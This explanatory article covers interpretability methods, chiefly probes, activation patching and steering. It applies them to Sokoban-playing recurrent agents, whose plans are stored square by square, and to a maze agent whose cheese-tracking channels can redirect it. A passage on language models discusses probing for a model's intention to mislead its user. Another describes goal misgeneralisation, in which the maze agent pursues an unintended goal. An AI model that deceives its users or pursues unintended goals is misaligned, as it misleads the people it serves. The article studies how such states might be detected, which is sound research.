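# Reading concepts from grid-playing agents and from language models: what spatial layout contributes

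## What makes a concept easy to probe for and check?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Training, rather than a programmer, sets a network's weights, which are often millions or billions of numbers without labels. Probing is one of the most widely used methods in the field. A researcher picks a concept that people understand, such as "this word is a noun" or "there is a wall here", and tests whether a small program can work it out from the network's intermediate values.

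Concepts have been easier to probe for and check in networks that play on a grid than in language models. In grid players (of mazes, Go, chess, or Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares), a fact about a square often turns up at the matching place in the network, and a researcher can check it against the game. Language models, which process text, offer few such facts. Several differences could explain this. Grid players often take pixels as input, and many keep the shape of the board from layer to layer. Researchers also tend to look for different sorts of concepts in them, and a game simulator supplies true answers, which ordinary conversation lacks. These differences usually occur together, so their effects are hard to separate.

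### Where the numbers sit

An activation is a number that a network computes while processing an input. Unlike weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with every input. Networks compute activations in layers, using the results of earlier layers to compute later ones.

In a convolutional layer, the activations form a block of height × width × channels. Each channel is a grid with one number per location. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) gives the example of a colour image, which has red, green and blue channels. In deeper layers, training determines what the channels hold. An 8 × 8 × 32 block has 32 grids of 64 numbers, so each location has a column of 32 numbers, one from each grid. To compute the next block, the network slides a small array of weights, called a kernel, across the grid. At each location, it multiplies the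 weights by the activations they cover and sums the results. The weights are the same at every location, so a kernel that responds to a box in one corner also responds to a box in another.

A convolutional layer with kernel width $k$, a border of $p$ zeros on each side and a step of $s$ squares turns an input of width $i$ into an output of width $\lfloor (i+2p-k)/s \rfloor + 1$. These choices determine whether the layer keeps the board's shape. With an 8-wide board, a 3-wide kernel, a border of one zero and a step of one, the output width is also 8, so the layer has one location per square. If the step is two instead, the output width is 4, and there is only one location for every four squares.

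Spatial correspondence is a match between positions in a layer and positions in the environment. Giving the layer the same shape as the grid makes this match possible but doesn't guarantee it. A trained network could still store a fact about one square at its neighbour's location, or spread it over the whole grid, so researchers have to test for the correspondence. A location can also hold facts about other squares, because a 3-wide kernel passes information one square per layer. After several layers, the column of activations at one square can depend on boxes and walls several squares away.

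Most language models are transformers, and a transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. A token is a unit of text, such as a word piece; in a model trained on game records it may be a single move. For each token position the transformer keeps one vector, the residual stream, and updates it at every layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this vector as the means by which layers pass results to one another: each layer takes its input from it and adds its own output back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as

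$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention step. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each position alone.

A transformer's positions follow the order of the text, so none corresponds to row 3, column 4 of a board unless the text happens to list the squares one by one. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the vector at one token often carries information about other tokens, which would make it even harder to choose a position to probe.

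Concepts are also hard to locate within the vector because the architecture doesn't single out individual coordinates. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A concept may therefore lie along any direction, meaning any weighted combination of coordinates. Convolutional networks typically apply their nonlinear step to each channel separately, which makes single channels more likely to be meaningful but doesn't guarantee it. A model may also represent more concepts than the vector has coordinates, which is called superposition. Some researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and look for concepts among those features.

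### Probes and what to compare them with

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. The researcher runs the frozen network on many inputs, saves the activations from one layer, labels each with the correct answer, and fits the probe to those pairs. The probing target consists of the concept, its labels and the activations given to the probe.

A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations $h$. It computes a score $w_k \cdot h + b_k$ for each possible answer $k$ and predicts the answer with the highest score. For a yes-or-no concept and a column of 32 channels, 32 weights and one constant are enough. Since a convolutional network applies the same weights at every location, a researcher can usually fit one probe for all squares, so a single 8 × 8 board yields 64 training examples.

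Accuracy can mislead when most squares on the board have the same label. Suppose boxes will leave 2 of the 64 squares. A probe that predicts "no" everywhere is right on 97 per cent of squares but finds neither of those two. Macro F1, a score from 0 to 1, makes this failure visible by giving each class equal weight. For each class, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions of that class that were right with the share of true cases it found, and macro F1 is the average across classes. The probe that always predicts "no" scores 0.98 on "no", 0 on "yes", and 0.49 overall.

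A nonlinear probe adds one or more hidden layers and can detect concepts that no weighted sum of the activations would reveal. It can also compute a concept that the network itself never computed. Hewitt and Liang point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. In the extreme case, a Sokoban probe would solve the puzzle by itself.

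Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, reports an argument for using the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain, as well as several arguments for simpler probes. The choice seems to depend on what one wants to measure. Total information is a poor guide for a board game, because the raw board already determines much about which boxes can go where. A linear probe comes closer to measuring what the network has already computed, in a form that the next layer could extract with a weighted sum.

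The obvious check is to compare the probe with a baseline probe trained on the raw input, as Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) do for a Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. If the baseline does about as well as the probe on the activations, there is little reason to think the network represents the concept. A baseline that receives only a single square is easy to beat, because it has no information about neighbouring squares, while the activations at that location may already combine information from a wide area. A baseline that receives more of the grid makes a harder test. Some researchers also probe a copy of the network with random weights.

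Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise. In the part-of-speech version, they assign each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and use that tag wherever the word occurs. The tags are meaningless, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 95 per cent on real tags and 90 per cent on random ones would have a selectivity of 5 points, and its high accuracy on the real tags would be weak evidence about what the network represents.

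Belinkov notes that this design suits properties of single words and carries over less clearly to whole sentences. The control also has to match the shortcut a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could score well just by recovering a state's position in the chain of reasoning, so one control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Similarly, on a board where boxes rarely leave the squares along the outer wall, a probe can beat chance by recovering location alone.

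### Decoding is not use

None of these comparisons shows that the network uses the concept. Belinkov attributes this to the procedure, in which the network learns its task, the probe then learns a different one, and no step connects the probe's score to the network's output. A layer can contain information from earlier processing that later layers ignore. The probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the concept. A network might also encode a property that its task never required. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy studied that case in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) by training networks on data where the property cannot help with the task, then probing for it.

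A low score doesn't show that a concept is absent either, since the concept may be present in a form the probe cannot express. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, distinguish the information that is present from the information that is used, and treat neither as a proxy for the other. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports separate scores for how well a linear readout recovers a relation and how much the recovered directions control the model's word predictions. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and other methods to test them.

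Testing for use means changing activations in mid-run and watching the output. Ablation removes or zeroes part of the activations, for instance one channel, to see what depends on it. A more selective version, amnesic probing, takes out only the direction $w$ that a linear probe found, replacing $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

If removing the information makes the behaviour fail, the information probably mattered. But the failure may instead come from the edit producing values that never occur when the network runs normally. If the behaviour doesn't change, the network may still have used the information and had a second copy elsewhere.

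Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list four other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads a language model to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads it to "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt, but with the activation at one layer and one token position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the copied activation carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change the outcome.

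Steering changes a network's activations during a run to change its behaviour in a chosen way. The simplest method adds a vector $v$ to the activations $h$, giving $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction $v$ can come from a linear probe's weights or from the difference between average activations on two sets of inputs. If steering works, that is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour. It is weaker evidence about how the network normally produces the behaviour because, as Barez and colleagues caution, the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through an unintended pathway.

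### Four requirements for a clean target

Edits teach the most when the researcher can say beforehand what ought to happen. Together with the weaknesses of probes, this suggests what a convenient target would look like. A probing target is clean if it meets four requirements:

1. The researcher knows the place, meaning which activations to read.
2. The researcher knows the unit, meaning which concept to look for and at what grain.
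3. Someone can check the label without consulting the network's activations.
4. The researcher knows the correct effect of an edit before making it.

In a hypothetical example, a network plays Sokoban on an 8 × 8 board and keeps an 8 × 8 grid in every layer. The concept is "a box will be pushed right off square (3,4)", with rows counted first. The place to probe is the activations at row 3, column 4, and the unit is one square and one direction. To get the label, the researcher lets the agent finish the level and checks whether the next box to leave that square went right. The effect of an edit follows from the rules of the game. If the agent was about to push the box down, strengthening "right" and weakening "down" at that square should make it walk to (3,3) and push the box to (3,5) instead. If a wall stands on (3,5), that push is impossible, so the researcher knows in advance that the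 edit cannot produce it.

Even in this case, the choice of where to probe depends on a spatial correspondence between the activations and the grid, which probing still has to confirm. Calling the activations a plan also takes further argument, because the label records what the agent did.

It is unclear where in a language model to look for a concept like "the model intends to mislead the user". The intention might be represented at the last token of the user's question, at the first token of the answer, or across many positions, and in any of dozens of layers. It is also unclear whether the concept applies to a sentence or to a whole conversation, and people will disagree about whether it covers flattery or the omission of an awkward fact. Labeling examples is even harder, because a model can make an honest mistake or mislead with a true statement, and it is often impossible to tell from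 the transcript alone whether it meant to mislead.

Language models have no grid, but researchers can still choose a fixed place to probe and supply a label that anyone can check. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instruct a language model to judge factual statements incorrectly, then read the activations at the final token of the prompt in one layer. But the label marks an instruction to answer incorrectly, and a model that follows this instruction isn't necessarily misleading the person who gave it.

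The edit is no easier to judge. Once the intention is removed, the model might tell the truth, decline to answer, or repeat the falsehood in good faith, and the concept doesn't determine which would be correct. In a true-or-false task, an edit that changes "true" to "false" makes the answer right for some statements and wrong for others. Tiwari and colleagues interpret an edit's effect only where the model still produces a valid "True" or "False". This excludes cases where the edit simply broke the model's output, but it doesn't settle which answer the edit should produce.

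Language models can meet some of the four requirements. In the Eiffel Tower example, an atlas supplies the label, and "Paris" is the known effect of a successful edit. But the researcher doesn't know where in the model to look, so patching experiments usually sweep across layers and positions.

### Two contrasts that often run together

The box is a square-level concept in a game agent, with a separate value for each square of the board, while the intention is a global concept in a language model, with one value for the whole situation. Because both the kind of model and the kind of concept differ, comparing the two directly cannot show which difference matters. Two other cases can help separate these differences. A game agent may encode who is winning, which is a global concept, and a language model given a written maze may encode what each cell contains, which is a square-level concept.

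| | Square-level concept | Global concept |
|---|---|---|
| Game agent | Which way will a box leave this square? | Who is winning? |
| General language model | Is there a wall in this cell of a written maze? | Is the model answering deceptively? |

Researchers have tested all four combinations, but each row of the table still groups several properties together. Game agents tend to have grid-shaped input, grid-shaped layers and a simulator that supplies labels, while a general language model usually has none of these. Some networks have only some of these properties. For example, a transformer that learns a board game from lists of moves has a simulator to check it against and a board it could represent, but no grid in its input or layers.

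## How do Sokoban agents store their plans square by square?

Sokoban agents nearly meet all four requirements for a clean target. Researchers have probed and edited two separately trained networks of the same design, which allows a fairly detailed test of whether a network can keep a plan on a grid that matches the board.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four target squares. When it steps into a box, the box moves one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The agent cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there. If that corner is not a target, the level is lost, so a good player has to look ahead.

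In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out moves and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The networks had no built-in game simulator or search procedure, yet the best design solved 99 per cent of the test levels. It solved considerably more levels when it had extra time before its first move. Extra time helps a player that plans, but this behaviour alone cannot show whether the network contains a plan, or where the plan would be.

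The design is called a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a network layer with a memory that it carries from one step to the next, and a ConvLSTM keeps that memory as a block of height × width × channels. DRC(3,3) has three such layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each run is a tick, so every move comes after nine layers' worth of computation. At each tick, a layer updates its memory $c$, known as the cell state, and computes an output $h$:

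$$c_{\text{new}} = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot j, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}}).$$

Here $f$ controls how much of the old memory the layer keeps, $i \odot j$ is what the layer adds to it, and $o$ controls how much of the memory appears in the output. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entries at the same location in the same channel, so this step moves no information between squares. The layer moves information between squares when it computes $f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$, using 3-wide convolutions over the encoded board, the output of the layer below and its own previous output.

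Guez and colleagues also added a shortcut that lets the network spread information across the whole board. Each layer takes the mean and the maximum of every channel over the board and feeds the result back to all locations at the next tick.

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) on an 8 × 8 board, which the agent receives as symbols rather than as a picture. Each layer's cell state keeps the board's shape and holds 32 numbers per square (8 × 8 × 32). After 250 million moves of training, the agent solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had not seen before.

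### Labels from the finished episode

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would store facts about individual squares. They picked two such facts, each with five classes: up, down, left, right and never.

- **Agent Approach Direction** is the direction in which the agent will be moving the next time it steps onto the square.
- **Box Push Direction** is the direction in which the agent will push the next box that leaves the square.

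Both concepts depend on what the agent does later, so the researcher uses the record of the finished episode to label all 64 squares at every step. Suppose the agent pushes a box right off square (3,4) at step 14 and pushes another box down off it at step 30. The Box Push Direction of (3,4) is "right" until the first push, then "down" until the second, and "never" for the rest of the episode.

These labels are easy to check because they require no human judgment. They are specific to one agent, since another agent might solve the same level by a different route. They also miss changes of plan. If the network plans one route at step 3 and switches to a better one at step 5, a probe that correctly reads the first route is marked wrong, so we shouldn't expect even a perfect probe to get a perfect score.

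### What one location reveals

The smallest probe takes the 32 activations at one location and predicts the label of the matching square. With five classes, it has 32 × 5 = 160 weights. A larger version takes the activations from the 3 × 3 patch of locations around the square and has 9 × 32 × 5 = 1,440 weights. Bush and colleagues trained separate probes for each of the three layers, using about 106,600 board positions from 3,000 episodes. Each position has 64 squares, giving about 6.8 million labelled squares in total, so a probe with 160 weights is unlikely to memorise them.

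Their baseline probes received the contents of the same single square or 3 × 3 patch of the raw board. The F1 scores for Agent Approach Direction, on levels that the probes had not met in training, were as follows:

| Class | Layer 3, one location | Raw board, one square | Layer 3, 3 × 3 patch | Raw board, 3 × 3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.985 | 0.905 | 0.988 | 0.929 |
| Up | 0.840 | 0.000 | 0.874 | 0.330 |
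| Down | 0.826 | 0.000 | 0.873 | 0.346 |
| Left | 0.796 | 0.000 | 0.873 | 0.353 |
| Right | 0.813 | 0.226 | 0.871 | 0.352 |
| **Macro F1** | **0.852** | **0.226** | **0.896** | **0.462** |

The five-class average is (0.985 + 0.840 + 0.826 + 0.796 + 0.813) / 5 ≈ 0.85 for the one-location probe and about 0.23 for its baseline. The baseline does well on "never", the label of most squares, but fails on the directions, which make up a plan.

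The baseline succeeds only on "right". A single square of the raw board can only be in one of seven states, and the baseline seems to predict "right" wherever there is a box. Its precision on "right", the share of those predictions that were correct, is 0.2707 for both concepts. This match is expected, because the agent can only step onto a box's square by pushing the box off in the direction it is moving, so the two concepts must agree there.

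The results for Box Push Direction are similar. The one-location probe reaches a macro F1 of 0.87 at layer 1, 0.93 at layer 2 and 0.87 at layer 3, compared with 0.25 for the baseline.

These scores show that the information is present, and comparing patch sizes tests whether it is stored at the matching location. If the network spread each fact over several neighbouring locations, a probe that reads one location would miss much of it and score far below a probe that reads nine. For Agent Approach Direction at layer 3, going from one location to nine raises the score only from 0.85 to 0.90, while the baseline doubles from 0.23 to 0.46. Patches of 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 also add little. Bush and colleagues, who had expected local storage and designed their probes around it, conclude that the agent stores each fact at its matching location.

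The contrast with the baseline is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe scoring 0.85 has less room to improve than one scoring 0.23. Both close about 30 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The better evidence is that, for most squares, thirty-two numbers from a single location are enough to predict where the agent will come from many steps later, and that the same weights work all over the board.

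Even when an agent stores its plan square by square, researchers still have to find which layers hold it. In a DRC with nine layers and one tick per move, Bush and colleagues could read Box Push Direction reliably only at layers 6 to 8, and Agent Approach Direction only at layers 8 and 9.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probe's predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to join up into routes from boxes to targets. The predictions also became more accurate, as measured by macro F1, while the agent was held still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. The board did not change during the wait, so this improvement is hard to explain if the probes were picking up fixed habits, such as a tendency to enter corridors from one end.

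### Steering the agent onto the longer route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses these facts by steering it with the probes' weights. To shift a square towards one of the five classes, they added the one-location probe's vector of 32 weights for that class to the cell state at that square. They built 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 25 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. They then reflected and rotated these to make 200 levels of each type. Without steering, the agent takes the short option.

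The edit had two parts. At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" at the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route, and stopped once the agent had made that move. An edit succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the whole level by the long route. As a control, they repeated everything with vectors from untrained probes with random weights, scaled to about the same length. The success rates, in per cent, are averages over five probes:

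| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, random probes | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The highest success rate, 98.8 per cent, is for steering the agent, but the layer 3 result for steering a box is more convincing. Random vectors also sent the agent down the long path in 27.8 per cent of cases at layer 3, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so some of them must have worked very well and others hardly at all. The agent has only two paths to choose from, so anything that spoils the short one may be enough. A further test fits this reading: when the researchers left out the "never" vectors and edited only the direction, success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. Steering a box is harder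 to do by accident, and at layer 3 it succeeded in 80.6 per cent of cases, against 4.1 per cent with random vectors. The gap is much smaller at layer 1.

Edits succeeded less often when the vectors were multiplied by a small factor, which changed too little, or by a large one, which drove the activations outside their normal range. Editing more squares along the long route helped when the vectors were weak but did harm when they were strong.

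Bush and colleagues also tried to make the agent play better. They built 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor with another box and target inside. The agent fails all of them unless it has time to wait. Edits at the mouth of the corridor let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. But editing the box's direction at layer 2 worked no better here than a random vector, even though probes read that direction best at that layer.

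Handmade levels with two open routes are a gentle test. In Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the levels are standard ones from the hardest set, and the network is a different DRC(3,3), trained for 2 billion steps. Their probes take in the activations of all three layers at one square. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they make the smallest change that raises the probe's score for the wanted direction to a chosen level $\alpha$. For a probe with weights $p$, that is

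$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p),$$

and they set the scores of the other classes to zero. An edit counts as successful if the box or the agent then moves in the new direction.

On average, these edits worked in 49.3 per cent of cases for boxes and 7.1 per cent for the agent's own movement. The rates were not higher partly because edits tended to have no effect when the push would have ruined the level, for instance by leaving a box stuck against a wall. The researchers therefore added a best-case score, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without such an obvious dead end. This score was 82.5 per cent for boxes and 20.7 per cent for the agent.

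These failures complicate the fourth requirement for a clean target, a known correct effect, because an agent that plans should avoid some pushes that the rules allow. If the agent doesn't make the push, the edit may not have changed the stored plan, or the rest of the plan may have overridden it. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that they changed only one square, so the activations at other squares still held information that contradicted the edit.

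### Reading the plan without a probe

A probe combines 32 or more channels into one score. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) manually inspected the output $h$ of all 96 channels (three layers of 32) in the network from the 2024 study and found that many can be read directly, without a probe. Each of these channels corresponds to a direction, and a strong activation at a square means that a box there will move in that direction.

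| Group | What the channels mark | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Future pushes in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Future steps in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action | The very next move | 8 |
| Entity | Mostly targets, some boxes and the agent | 8 |
| No label | Nothing that the researchers could identify | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels, and the other 37 are non-path channels. To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the board and the agent's later moves. For box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations, compared with 0.21 when they used the board alone. Including later moves also raised the correlation for the unlabelled channels, from 0.16 to 0.40, so those channels may hold some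 of the plan too.

Only about a quarter of the 96 channels line up exactly with the squares they describe. Nearly all the rest are one square off, in row, column or both, and one is two rows off. Some channels also mark a planned move with a negative number instead of a positive one. A researcher who knows a channel's offset and sign can still read it easily, but one who assumes that square (3,4) is stored at location (3,4) will sometimes read a neighbouring square instead. The offsets are another reason why a 3 × 3 patch might help a probe a little even when storage is local.

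The probing label Box Push Direction covers only the next push off a square, but the network's channels can also store a later one. In the example above, a second box leaves (3,4) later, in another direction. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so only one direction stays active. The long-term channel can hold the later push until the first box has gone, then pass it to the short-term channel.

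To find out whether the network depends on the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues set each channel's previous value to zero and had the network recompute it from the previous observation alone. This removes anything built up over several moves but keeps what the network can compute at once. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 non-path channels. Because there are more path channels, they also repeated the test on a random 37 of them, which still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

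This is good evidence that the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next. The other channels can still be important, because losing its memory has little effect on a channel that the network can refill at every step. The next-action channels are an example. They are in the group with the small loss, but editing them changes the agent's move about 99 per cent of the time.

### Why a probe can predict well and steer badly

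The same network now had two handles on its plan, the probes of 2024 and the path channels, and the researchers compared how often an edit through each one changed what happened next:

| Edit | Through channels | Through probes (best case) |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes found a representation that predicts the plan but is not the one that causes the moves. A probe is trained to use any channel that helps predict the label, whether or not later layers use that channel. Suppose that one channel causes a push and a second is only correlated with it. If the second is less noisy, the probe may give it a weight of 0.8 and the first a weight of 0.2. By the formula above, the smallest edit that raises the probe's score by 1 then changes the first channel by only 0.2/0.68 ≈ 0.29 and the second by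 0.8/0.68 ≈ 1.18, so most of the change goes to a channel that has no effect on the push.

This explanation is plausible for the agent's movement, where the difference is large. For boxes, the difference is under four points, with margins of error of 2.1 and 2.5, and the two experiments may not have used levels of the same difficulty. Intervening with a box probe appears to work nearly as well as intervening on the channels themselves. Even the 53.2 per cent figure probably understates the effect of the agent-movement channels, because they matter only when the agent is walking without pushing a box, and the researchers included other cases too.

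The low probe score of 20.7 per cent is compatible with the 98.8 per cent that Bush and colleagues report for the agent's path, because the tests differed. Bush and colleagues edited several squares over many steps, in levels with an open alternative, and on a different network. The later test required one changed move at an arbitrary point in a hard level.

Path channels seem to recur across training runs. In each of four more networks of the same design, an automatic method based on how well each channel predicts future moves found 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels. However, all the evidence on path channels comes from DRC(3,3) playing Sokoban.

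### How much depended on choosing the right concept

Bush and colleagues had to guess which concepts to look for, and some other guesses would have worked nearly as well. They tried Agent Exit Direction, the direction in which the agent next leaves a square, and a one-location probe read it moderately less well than the approach direction. The two are closely related because leaving (3,4) to the right and entering (3,5) by moving right are the same move, recorded one square apart. When they probed only for whether the agent would step on a square again, scores rose only slightly, so the network holds the direction as well as the path. Probes did far worse at reading the agent's action a fixed number of steps ahead, which is not tied to a particular square.

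A recent experiment with AI systems gives some idea of how hard the guess is. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms plans. The research agents had no access to the web or to the findings of Bush and colleagues. Chung co-wrote both papers. Du and Chung divided the earlier findings into 11 parts, and the research agents in their multi-agent environment, Station, recovered 75.8 per cent of them on average. They did better at probing than at editing or at explaining how the plan comes about.

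The language models behind them may have seen the original paper in training. But recall alone is unlikely to explain the result, because two other research systems built on the same models, and given the same grid-shaped network and simulator, recovered only 6.1 to 19.2 per cent. According to Du and Chung, those two systems chose unsuitable probing targets early on, which held back their later work on planning and editing.

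## How far can a maze agent's goal be located and moved inside the network?

The path channels of a Sokoban network mark squares along a route. The agent's goal, where the route ends, might have its own representation. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for one in an agent that receives a picture of a maze. They found channels that track the goal object's position, and they could often redirect the agent by changing a single number in the network.

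### A mouse with two destinations

The agent is a mouse that starts at the bottom left of a maze and earns a reward when it reaches a piece of cheese. At each step, the network receives a 64 × 64 colour image and assigns a probability to each possible move. It has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights. Unlike the Sokoban networks, it has no memory from one step to the next.

Langosco and colleagues trained this network to study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

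Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of mazes. One of these was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which should not matter to an agent whose choice depends only on the number of steps. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse pursue it. The evidence for this is thin, because straight-line distance and walking distance are strongly correlated, and the model's accuracy drops only to 81.7 per cent without the straight-line distance.

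### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 locations, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues compared these activations for different cheese positions and saw that the pattern in 11 channels moved with the cheese. The clearest example is channel 55, where the positive activations are at the cheese's location.

The spatial correspondence is coarser here than in Sokoban. A full-sized maze has 25 × 25 squares, so the channel's 256 locations have to cover 625 squares. Mini and colleagues multiplied a position in the channel by 25/16 to get the matching position in the maze. Each location therefore covers a patch about 1.6 squares wide, which is precise enough to pick out a part of the maze but not always to separate two neighbouring squares.

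The choice of layer also affects whether the goal can be located. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) inspected earlier layers of the same network. They saw activations at walls, paths and corners in the first layer. In a somewhat later layer, they found some channels that responded near the mouse but none that responded only at the cheese. A researcher who examined only these layers might have concluded that the network ignores the cheese.

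Finding channels by eye misses any channel that stores the cheese's location in a less visible form, and it doesn't show whether the network uses the channels it finds. To test this, Mini and colleagues patched the 11 channels with activations from a second maze, the donor. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, a donor with cheese in the same place should change nothing, even if its walls are completely different.

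Across 200 mazes, the most probable move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the donor maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The difference is good evidence that these channels mainly contribute the cheese's location. We shouldn't expect the first figure to be near 100, because the best move can stay the same when the cheese moves, and the mouse sometimes ignores the cheese. The 11 per cent suggests that the channels also carry something else that affects the move.

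A second measurement gives a less tidy result. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the donor's cheese makes a modest difference for the cheese channels and, as expected, almost none for the random channels. But replacing the cheese channels disturbs the network more than replacing random channels does, even when the donor's cheese is in the same place. Mini and colleagues found this result weaker than their hypothesis predicted, and they suspect that they had picked out channels with unusually large effects on the moves. Averaging also obscures a large change at one fork, because the average includes many squares where nothing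 changes.

### Moving the goal with one number

If channel 55 is a map of where the cheese is, writing a new location into it should redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues set one of the 32,768 activations to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and passed by the real cheese. It sometimes ignored the edited location, much as it sometimes ignores cheese.

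To measure this over whole mazes, they removed the cheese and targeted each open square in turn. These mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path from the start $s_0$ to the target $s_t$. With $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ as the probability of the correct move at step $i$, the score is

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path. Taking the mean makes long and short paths comparable. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, each with a smaller value of +1.0.

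The score of 0.647 is an average probability per move, not the rate at which the mouse reaches its target. On a ten-step path with that score, the chance of making all ten correct moves is $0.647^{10}$, or about 1.3 per cent. With a score of 0.695, it is about 2.6 per cent. The mouse may still arrive after a detour, which the score does not count. The scores also include squares that the mouse would have approached without any edit, because it tends to walk towards the top right. Mini and colleagues therefore compared edited and unedited runs at different distances from that route. The edits helped at every distance, although squares far from the route remained harder to reach.

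The small difference between 0.647 and 0.695 suggests that the 11 channels are largely redundant. Later layers can act on a location that appears in only one channel, even when the other ten show no cheese. But the channels are not identical, since editing all of them works better than editing one, and small gains per step add up over a long path.

Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the 11 channels are only part of how the network seeks cheese, and they did not find the other mechanisms. Some of the gap may also come from the edit, because one large number is a crude imitation of the pattern that real cheese produces.

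### A belief about the cheese or a motive to reach it?

Mini and colleagues call the cheese channels goal representations. An early reader of their results objected that channel 55 might instead encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief but need not change the agent's desire for cheese. On this view, editing the channel changes where the agent believes the cheese is without changing its goal.

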